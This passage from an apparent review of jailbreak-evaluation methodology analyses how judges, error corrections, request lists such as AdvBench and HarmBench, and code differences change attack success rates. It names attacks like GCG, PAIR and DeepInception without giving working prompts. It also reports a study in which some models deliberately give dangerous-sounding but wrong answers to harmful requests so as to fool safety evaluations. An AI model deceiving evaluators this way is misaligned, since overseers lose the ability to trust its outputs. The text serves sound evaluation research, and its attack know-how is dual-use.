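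Automated judges differ in the same way. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six that recur in recent papers. JailbreakRadar requires a relevant response with some substance, but the answer can be partial or fictionalised. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one. JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the response and checks whether they form a sufficiently complete answer. If a paper describes its scorer only as "an LLM judge", that judge could have applied any of these criteria.

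*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as successful if the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original request. The judge receives that request rather than the disguised prompt, which is sensible because a faithful answer to the disguised prompt may not address the original request. However, "fulfils" could mean anything from a fair attempt to a working plan.

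Even with human labels, researchers have to decide how to count partial answers. The JailbreakQR dataset contains 400 responses that people labelled as failed, partially successful or successful. Mu counted the partial successes as successes. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, dropped them for one of their tests, which left 262 responses. A success rate computed from the same labels would therefore mean something different in each paper.

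Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort responses into five classes that roughly follow the four definitions: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. They also measured how much the success rate falls under stricter definitions. For DeepInception on Vicuna, with 200 AdvBench requests, keyword matching gave 91.0%, StrongREJECT gave 30.5%, and a majority vote of five graduate students gave 13.5%. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same attack on a similar model and got 78% with keyword matching and 32% with the StrongREJECT instructions. The two studies' results are closer when the judge scores the content of the answer, but one comparison isn't enough to show that this holds generally.

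### Are the answers correct?

StrongREJECT began with a failed replication. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the opening of one alarming response. Souly and colleagues ran the same prompt, read the full responses, and found vague, generic steps with no usable information. This type of attack later scored 96.0% and 2.7% in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

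Souly and colleagues then had five people rate 1,361 responses from four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

Researchers suspected that jailbreaks which get past a model's safeguards also make its answers worse. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin already complies with harmful requests, so any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most, and they also tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless exam questions. That would explain the negative correlation, since an attack can prevent refusals in ways that make the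 answer worse.

Under the StrongREJECT instructions, a judge assesses whether an answer is convincing, and a wrong answer can be very convincing. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate errors. Wu and colleagues collected 154 such responses and scored them with several judges. StrongREJECT passed 95.5% of them. Their own method splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web searches and then checks the order of the steps. It still passed 42.2%. They did not verify that all 154 answers were wrong, so some of the passes may be right.

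They also took 137 harmless how-to guides and reordered the steps so that the instructions could not work. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% of the guides it had originally passed, compared with 61.0% for their method. When they rescored responses that four public datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks, they rejected 51.0%, 34.7% and 22.1% in three of them and none in the fourth. These rejections show disagreement with the original labels but do not prove the labels wrong. The checks cost about $200 per thousand responses, and the method still passes some instructions that are too vague to follow.

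Wu and colleagues attribute most of these rejections to false claims or faulty procedures, whereas Liu and colleagues found that incorrect answers were a small share of failures and unhelpful ones were common. The two findings are compatible. Liu and colleagues check for detail before correctness, so they label an answer that is both vague and wrong "unhelpful". Wu and colleagues started from responses already labeled successful, which would have excluded many of the vague ones.

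Checking a harmful answer takes expertise, and few researchers want to test one in practice. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by training or instructing models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in maths and biology. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

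$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before refusal training} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before refusal training}}$$

The accuracy when jailbroken counts only questions the model did not refuse. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% before the jailbreak to 45% after it, the tax is 50%. On school maths problems, the tax reached about 92% for PAIR but was very small for an attack that fills the prompt with examples. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, so the success rate was a poor guide to answer quality.

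Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the jailbreak tax was lower for larger models, but they compared only three sizes of a single model family. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five science benchmarks, and found that the tax clearly declined as models became more capable. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest thinking setting. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

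We can't combine the two sets of losses directly, because Nikolić and colleagues leave refused questions out of the jailbroken accuracy, while Zhu and colleagues divide by all the questions in the benchmark and keep the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak. Still, the contrast suggests that the gap between a convincing answer and a correct one depends heavily on the model. A reviewer could not work out what fraction of the answers behind an old 7B model's StrongREJECT rate were correct and apply that fraction to a current model's rate.

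Moving from a strict definition to a looser one is easier if researchers keep the separate ratings. Anyone with *r*, *s* and *c* for each response can recalculate the ASR at another threshold, or count every response the judge did not mark as a refusal as a success. Counting all non-refusals is still stricter than keyword matching, because under the StrongREJECT instructions, irrelevant answers count as refusals.

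Correctness also isn't relevant to every request. AdvBench includes requests for threatening letters and false accusations as well as technical instructions. As Nguyen and colleagues note, harassing text can itself be the harm, and a false accusation does damage because it is false. A study that required factual correctness for every request would count some of those harms as failed attacks.

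## Checking automated judges against human labels

Two judges can label the same response differently because they use different definitions of success or because one has misapplied its definition. For example, if a response only translates the request, counting it as a success is consistent with the keyword matching rule but would be an error under the StrongREJECT instructions.

Researchers estimate how often an automated judge errs by having people label a sample of responses and comparing their labels with the judge's. The error rates depend on how the labellers defined a successful attack. If one study's labellers count partial answers as successes and another's don't, the two attack success rates would measure different things even if both were corrected perfectly for the judges' errors.

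### How errors change the rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that a judge labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. If *a* is the true success rate, then on average, as Chouldechova and colleagues show:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\times a + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

They give an example of two models that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it gives the first model an average ASR of 60% and the second 46%. Those figures imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% for the first model, and 76% and 16% for the second. Most of the judge's errors on the first model are false positives, while most of its errors on the second are missed successes. Equal judge accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between models.

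Solving the equation for *a* gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\hat a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It brings both models in the example back to 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

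*ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports the counts needed for the correction. Among 279 labelled responses, the judge caught 104 of 122 violations and wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless responses, so its TPR was 85.2% and its FPR 9.6%. With this judge, a reported ASR of 50% would be corrected to 53%, and one of 20% to 14%. The judge overstates true rates below about 39% and understates those above. A reported ASR of 5% would give a negative result, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues' method sets to zero.

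The correction also adds uncertainty, because the TPR and FPR are themselves estimates. The variance is approximately:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \hat a^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1} + (1-\hat a)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

Here *p* is the reported ASR, *n* is the number of responses it was calculated from, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of real successes and real failures in the labelled sample. If the reported 50% came from 200 requests with one attempt each, the usual 95% interval would run from 43% to 57%, and the corrected interval would run from 43% to 64%.

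These formulas apply to verdicts on single responses. Under best-of-*K* scoring, each failed attempt is another chance for a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if all 50 attempts at each request failed, a judge with an FPR of 1% would still count about 39.5% of requests as successful, assuming its errors are independent. To correct a best-of-*K* rate, researchers need the judge's error rates for whole requests, including any step that selects the response to be judged.

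### When the correction fails

The correction works well if the TPR is far above the FPR and both are the same in the labelled sample as in the study. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it still works when the share of successes differs between the two, because the TPR depends only on real successes and the FPR only on real failures.

If the TPR is close to the FPR, the judge can barely tell successes from failures, and the correction magnifies every other error because it divides by the small difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how the correction can fail when two models share one set of error rates. On biology exam questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with shared error rates put Gemma 33.0 points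 behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The difference between TPR and FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false result, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Fiedler had better results with a version of prediction-powered inference. This method starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's rates on the full test and on that sample. It correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points. The method needs human labels for every model, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that its basic form becomes biased if the true success rate in the labelled sample differs from that in the test.

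Fiedler's warning about sharing error rates applies to a reviewer who uses a judge's error rates from one paper to correct the ASR in another. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that these rates can change with writing style alone. They had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful according to human labels, as bullet points, news or stories. Annotators who labeled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels almost perfectly. The table shows the results for the original responses and the stories. A perfect judge would flag 50% of each.

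| Judge | Missed successes, original / story | False positives, original / story | Share flagged, original / story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% / 36% | 22% / 14% | 55% / 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 70% | 10% / 4% | 30% / 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% / 2% | 12% / 18% | 54% / 58% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 12% / 6% | 55% / 47% |

The largest change was in the classifier released with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Its false negative rate, the share of real successes it missed, rose by 24 percentage points. That is 12 more misses among 50 harmful responses, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Bullet points slightly improved all four judges.

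If a reviewer corrected the HarmBench classifier's 39% for the stories using its error rates on the original responses, the result would be 26%, even further from the true 50%. Attacks that ask for fiction, such as DeepInception, could easily cause this problem. Nguyen and colleagues used a different classifier, which found no successes for DeepInception, but a similar weakness would explain that result.

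Judges' error rates also differ between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely made that mistake with other models. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports especially low agreement between a GPT judge and human labels on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models.

Researchers can check whether such differences threaten a particular conclusion. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), an annotator labelled 250 responses from four experimental conditions, oversampling those near the judge's threshold. With the sample reweighted to correct for this, using human labels would have changed the ASR by between −3.4 and +7.2 points, depending on the condition, and would not have reversed any of the main rankings. The paper concludes that judge error did not affect its findings. But two of the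 shifts differ by more than ten points, so the same judge could have reversed the ranking of conditions with closer ASRs.

### The Coin Flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026), the audit with the most pessimistic result, concluded that automated judges are on average only slightly better than a coin toss at evaluating attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues took 100 requests from HarmBench and ran five attacks on four open-weight models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. One attack repeated the unaltered request. A version of StrongREJECT fine-tuned as a judge then scored the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. The labellers used a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or above as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and used a commercial service for the rest. They reviewed 90 of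 the service's labels and agreed with 95%.

They tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. On responses to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Moving the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, because on Llama's responses another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

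With classes of equal size, an accuracy of 57% means the TPR exceeds the FPR by only 0.14. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by this difference, which makes the confidence interval at least seven times wider, so the correction would be of little use on responses like these.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but labels them 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round. It also states that the number of responses falls at each step of the scale from 1 to 5, so levels 3 to 5 can't contain more than 60% of the total. The counts are therefore more plausible than the percentages, and only about 22% of the labelled responses were harmful. This lower share makes the audit's case against StrongREJECT much stronger, because every one of these responses had passed it.

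### From best attack to worst

Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues compared on Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model. It fell to last place when they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision for that attack, meaning the share of flagged responses that people considered harmful.

Multiplying by precision makes sense if an evaluation stops at the first flagged response, since the success then depends on that one response being genuine. If an attack produces several flagged responses to a request, only one of them has to be genuine. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applies a version of the correction that allows for this:

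$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,1-(1-\mathrm{precision})^{F_i}\,\right]$$

*F<sub>i</sub>* is the number of flagged responses to request *i*. With a precision of 20%, a request with one flagged response adds 0.20 to the sum, and a request with ten adds 0.89. The formula assumes independent errors, but a judge that wrongly flags one response to a request will probably wrongly flag similar ones, so 0.89 is likely too high. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. Best-of-N's fall to last place therefore shows that a single flagged response from this attack is weak evidence of success, not that 10,000 attempts break fewer requests than other attacks do.

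Both versions leave out harmful responses that the judge failed to flag, so they can only lower an ASR. The Rogan-Gladen correction can also raise the ASR, but it requires labels for responses the judge did not flag.

### What labelling only flagged responses leaves out

Medical researchers call the problem partial verification bias. It occurs when patients are more likely to receive the definitive test if they tested positive on the test under study. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of a certain protein is above a threshold, so little is known about cancer in men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, verifying only the positives makes a test look better than it is at detecting disease and worse at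 ruling it out. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Schwinn and colleagues labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT flagged, because most attempts fail and labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. The labels can therefore be used to estimate StrongREJECT's precision, but not its TPR, FPR or overall accuracy. The other four judges were tested only on these flagged responses, which excluded the easy refusals that make up most of an ordinary test.

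Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses. 900 are plain refusals that every judge recognises, and StrongREJECT flags the other 100, of which 22 are harmful. A second judge that tosses a coin for each of those 100 will still be right about 950 of the 1,000, an accuracy of 95%. It will also flag about 50 responses, giving an ASR of 5%, more than twice the true rate of 2.2%. The same judge can therefore have high accuracy in a developer's validation test and near-chance accuracy in the audit.

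The absence of refusals doesn't fully explain the audit's result. Mu tested six judges on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini that also contained no refusals. Of these responses, 22% were successes, the same share as in the audit. A judge following the StrongREJECT instructions labeled 93.0% of the responses correctly, compared with 78% for a judge that labeled every response a failure. On a different dataset that did include refusals, the HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate. The responses in Schwinn and colleagues' audit were probably harder to judge, because each had already passed one judge and many came from small models after very many attempts.

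Some of the disagreement may also come from differing definitions. The labellers rated how far the model complied, whether or not its information was correct. Llama Guard and Aegis, two of the four judges, are moderation models that flag content in listed risk categories. A half-hearted answer can count as compliance without containing much that a moderation model should flag, and the resulting mismatch would count as a judge error in the audit.

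The audit is therefore best read as a test of whether other judges can check StrongREJECT's verdicts. They could barely distinguish its correct flags from its incorrect ones. Combining the judges did not help, and they were sometimes almost unanimous in a wrong verdict, so researchers can't rely on a second automated judge to confirm the successes that a first one reports.

### Audits that included rejected responses

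Two other audits labelled both the responses the judge had flagged and those it had rejected, and their judges erred in opposite directions. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the success rate was 54.9% according to the judge and 29.7% according to human labellers. Most of the judge's errors were false positives.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that their evaluator's errors were mostly missed successes. The evaluator counts a response as a success only if it passes separate scores for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Across 600 labelled responses, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those rates, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as about 39%.

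These error rates matter because a jailbreak counts as universal on the leaderboard only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as biology. At these rates, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75% on average. In biology, where the evaluator missed 33% of successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would average only 67%. FAR.AI still found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, perhaps because the evaluator missed fewer of their successes. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted, but argue that the errors don't change how the models compare.

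For two of the four models, the researchers labelled equal numbers of flagged and rejected responses. If fewer than half of the responses in the full test were flagged, this sample contains too many flagged responses and makes the evaluator seem to miss fewer successes than it does. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of the full test, but only if they labelled some rejected responses. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that the standard corrections used in medicine perform poorly when there are few false negatives, which suggests that labelling only a few rejected responses may not be enough.

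### Differences between kinds of harm

FAR.AI's evaluator missed 33% of successes in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so the mix of requests in a study can change the judge's overall error rate. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared broader categories, using six models to judge 356 responses from GPT-4o mini. Three hundred of the responses answered requests for advice or automated decisions in areas such as finance, and 56 answered requests involving violence, crime and similar topics.

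The researchers translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each judge kept the same safety verdict. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for the violence group and from 0.09 to 0.58 for the advice group, excluding one judge that gave every advice response the same verdict. Raw agreement can hide low consistency. The judge with an alpha of 0.09 gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time because it put nearly all the responses in the same class.

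One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe because it held that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. That is a different definition of safety, and its ratings would count as errors against human labels only if the labellers disagreed with that definition. The study had no human labels, so it measured consistency rather than accuracy. GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violent requests or gave standard disclaimers, which may have made those responses easier to judge.

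### What a study has to publish

Reviewers can correct an ASR later only if the study publishes the four counts that compare the judge's verdicts with human labels: successes identified correctly, successes missed, failures mistaken for successes, and failures identified correctly. An accuracy or agreement figure isn't enough, because very different error rates can produce the same figure. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately for each target model and attack. Fiedler also recommends confidence intervals for the error rates and, when a study compares models, for the difference in judge quality between them.

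The counts are usable only if the study also explains how the researchers chose which responses to label, in enough detail to reweight them, and whether each label applies to a single response or a whole request. Nguyen and colleagues also ask for the labelling instructions, how labellers resolved disagreements, and whether labellers knew which attack or model they were judging. For the automated judge, they ask for the model version, instructions, original scores and threshold.

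It is expensive to label enough responses to estimate a judge's error rates separately for each combination of attack and target model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate that it takes about 200 labels to get a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points, however many responses the judge scores, if the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and the reported attack success rate is 30%. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment had 24 combinations, so at 200 labels each it would need about 4,800 labels.

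If a judge is weak, it may be better to use human labels alone. A team that can collect 200 labels could label 200 randomly chosen responses and report the share that succeeded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared this option with the corrected verdicts of seven judges on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, and the human labels alone gave the more precise estimate every time. Their formula implies that a judge equally good at recognising successes and failures must be right more than about 85% of the time before its corrected verdicts can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. Some judges reach that level on easier tasks.

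Researchers should also keep the responses themselves. A reviewer who has them can run one judge on responses from several studies and have people label a new sample under one definition, even if the original papers reported no error rates.

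## Choosing the requests: AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Even if a judge recognises compliance perfectly, the ASR also depends on which requests the researchers chose. If half the requests on a list are harmless, a model that answers those and refuses every harmful one still has an ASR of 50%. Many researchers take their requests from public lists, and AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are among the best known.

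### How the lists came about

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench together with the GCG attack. The paper describes 500 harmful instructions, but the released file contains 520, as noted in *SEMA* (2026), a paper on multi-turn jailbreaks. The AdvBench team wanted to find a single string of characters that would make a model attempt as many of the instructions as possible. They did not address what models should refuse, and noted only that most models with safety training would not comply if asked directly. That was enough for testing an attack, but it doesn't make the list a representative sample of harmful requests.

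AdvBench is also repetitive. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 requests about bombs. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared every pair of requests and found that, at a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of requests were near-identical to another. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems.

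Repetition makes a result look more precise than it is. Suppose the 520 requests fall into 104 groups of five, and the requests in each group always succeed or fail together. The 95% interval around an ASR of 50% would be about ±10 percentage points instead of ±4, because the list contains only 104 independent tests. Many papers use just 50 of the requests, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Choosing those 50 carefully can remove the duplicates, but the sample is still small.

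*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that by early 2024 researchers had evaluated attacks in at least nine different ways, with comparisons that rarely overlapped. To replace these evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4 to merge the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary, which they used as a guide to write requests that would break laws or widely held norms. HarmBench has 510 requests in seven categories, 400 with text only and 110 with images. Of the text requests, 100 come with background material so specific that a search engine could hardly supply the answer, and another 100 ask for copyrighted text.

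HarmBench also came with a classifier as the judge and a fixed response length of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Mazeika and colleagues found that length alone could change an ASR by up to 30% under keyword matching. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge is the real problem, since extra text at the end of a response can hardly make the harmful content before it harmless. Length affects keyword matching because a longer response has more chances to include a phrase from the refusal list.

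Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) released *JailbreakBench* two months later. They criticised many existing lists for containing duplicates or requests that no model could fulfil, and assembled 100 distinct requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Eighteen came from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55 were new. Each has a harmless counterpart, which helps to identify models that refuse anything on a sensitive topic. For example, a request for a fake charity's business model is paired with a question about businesses that have misused donations.

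To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 responses. Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, and keyword matching 56.0%. They also standardised the system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and the settings for generating responses, and published the jailbreak prompts so that others could check them. They did not standardise the attacks, because a good attacker adapts to each defence. They recorded the number of queries but did not limit it, and on one defended model the leaderboard showed an average of 25 queries for one attack and 12.8 million for another. JailbreakBench would therefore not have settled the dispute between Generation Exploitation and GCG.

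### How researchers use the lists in 2026

The original scores on these lists are now mostly of historical interest because they describe models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, but the lists are still widely used. Golchin and Wetter counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of their main derivatives, including JailbreakBench. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) presents HarmBench as a response to fragmented and inconsistent evaluations.

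Some of the fragmentation has returned because studies use different parts of the same list. Two papers from February 2026 use all 520 AdvBench requests but different parts of HarmBench. *SEMA* keeps only the standard text requests, while *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses a sample of 300. In *Position*, which argues that safety evaluations of language models lack robustness, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) cite papers that cut their lists to 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, and note that many such papers barely document how they chose the requests. Reviewers therefore can't tell which requests a study used from the name "HarmBench" alone.

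### Are the requests really harmful?

Chu and colleagues built their own list partly because AdvBench is repetitive. They merged the usage policies of five companies into 16 categories and collected ten requests for each, and two people checked that every request violated the policy for its category. The baseline rate ranged from 31% for Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna. The average across eight models was 6% for hate and harassment, 86% for political activities and 94% for failing to disclose the use of AI.

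Either the models were remarkably unsafe in some categories or the requests were not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore read the ten political requests alongside the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying with one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. Many of the ten ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write scripts for a campaign, without naming a candidate or an audience. A model that answers yes and asks for details has not yet produced any campaign material. In Chu and colleagues' published example responses, Llama 3 refused the one request that would clearly violate the policy.

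This is a failure of content validity, which is how well a test's items represent what the test is supposed to measure. An arithmetic exam made up mostly of spelling questions would have low content validity even if the examiner marked every answer correctly. Similarly, a model could refuse the one clear violation, answer the other nine requests and get an ASR of 90% for political activities. Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks were highly effective in this category despite OpenAI's explicit ban. However, the average ASR across their attacks was 67%, below the 86% baseline, so many of the attacks evidently got in the way of requests that the models would have answered anyway.

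Hong and colleagues saw this happen on a different set of requests. When attacks rewrote the requests for five open-weight models, an average of 20.3% went from getting a harmful answer to getting a harmless one, in some cases because the model couldn't understand the new wording. The figure for six commercial models was 4.2%.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined only one category this closely, and another reader might classify some of the borderline requests differently. But they give their reasons for each request, which shows what a useful check involves. Two annotators had already approved all 160 requests, so human review alone doesn't guarantee content validity. A request can also become more or less valid as policies change, and OpenAI has revised its policies several times since Chu and colleagues' study. Beyer and colleagues found a similar problem in AdvBench, which includes questions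 about drugs that are legal in some countries. They recommend testing only requests that most or all developers consider harmful, so that a model doesn't lose points for answering requests its developer chose to allow.

### How the mix of categories changes the rate

Two lists of valid requests can give different ASRs. In this invented example, two models are tested with the same attack and judge. List 1 has 75 fraud requests and 25 weapons requests, and list 2 has the reverse.

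| | Success on fraud | Success on weapons | ASR on list 1 | ASR on list 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 65% | 35% |
| Model B | 88% | 28% | 73% | 43% |

Model B is 8 points more vulnerable in both categories. But if one paper tests model A on list 1 and another tests model B on list 2, the published rates will be 65% and 43%, and model A will look far more vulnerable.

A reviewer can correct for this if both papers report results by category. For example, giving the two categories equal weight produces 50% for model A and 58% for model B. Epidemiologists adjust for age in the same way when they compare death rates between two populations. In practice, the correction is harder because the lists divide harm differently. HarmBench has seven categories, JailbreakBench has ten, and Chu and colleagues' list has 16.

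Comparing categories also requires their requests to be about equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers rarely calibrate this, so a model might face a much easier test on adult content than on hate speech. They would accept a comparison between categories if the requests came from real use of a deployed system, because the rates would then show how often the model complies with each kind of harmful request in practice.

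Researchers may also choose requests for their difficulty. Hong and colleagues took 100 requests from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a third list. They chose 50 that models often answered without an attack, which are a hard test for defences, and 50 that models rarely answered without one, which are a hard test for attacks. Baseline rates on this set ranged from 0% for GPT-5.2 to 55.2% for Ministral 8B. The design suits comparisons on the same 100 requests, but a different split between the two kinds would have changed the rates.

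### Small lists

Most of the common lists have between 100 and 500 harmful requests, which can be too few to show which of two models is safer. Beyer and colleagues illustrated this by reanalysing a 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts they estimated from a chart. Of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, o1 answered 232 and Claude 222, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* ≈ 0.12). On 313 harmful requests, an automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* ≈ 0.004). With human labels, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (*p* ≈ 0.38). Because both models received the same requests, comparing them request by request might have been more sensitive, but that would require the individual results. Beyer and colleagues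 add that the original paper's larger internal tests still support its conclusions.

Pooling normally makes up for small studies, but it helps less if they all use the same list of requests. Suppose ten teams run the same attack on the same model with the same 50 requests, and every request gives the same result each time. A standard meta-analysis would treat this as 500 observations and report an interval of about ±4 points around an ASR of 50%. The interval for harmful requests in general should still be ±14 points, the same as for a single study, because the teams have tested only 50 distinct requests. A reviewer can allow for the overlap only if the papers identify their requests.

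### One name, several implementations

Two papers can use the same attack, model and requests and still run different experiments, because their code differs. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with the first 100 HarmBench requests and varied details such as the formatting of the conversation and the numerical precision of the model. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% across setups that a careful researcher might choose. With 100 requests per setup, some of that spread could be chance, but leaving out the system prompt lowered the ASR to 47%. In a separate test on Llama 2, the ASR was 91% when the code handled one invisible spacing character correctly and 63% when it did not.

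*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a software toolbox, partly by the same group, meant to remove such differences. It contains corrected versions of 12 attacks and records the queries, running time and computation each one uses. In its tests, the corrections raised the ASR by up to 28% with the same model, requests and attack algorithm. Other errors in existing code can also inflate the ASR. Some programs count attacks made of token sequences that no user could type, and the toolbox's stricter filter found additional cases in 94% of GCG runs.

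A companion package, JudgeZoo, does the same for 13 judges and warns users when their settings differ from the originals. But it can't make different judges agree. When Beyer and colleagues scored about 5.3 million responses with both HarmBench's classifier and a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge, the gap between their scores varied widely, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models.

*AdversariaLLM* acknowledges that earlier toolboxes had limited uptake, which Beyer and colleagues blame on inflexible, overly complicated code and an academic system that gives researchers little credit for maintaining it. Papers also differ on basic facts about the lists. *AdversariaLLM* lists HarmBench as having 520 requests, while Mazeika and colleagues report 510.

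### The case for and against shared lists

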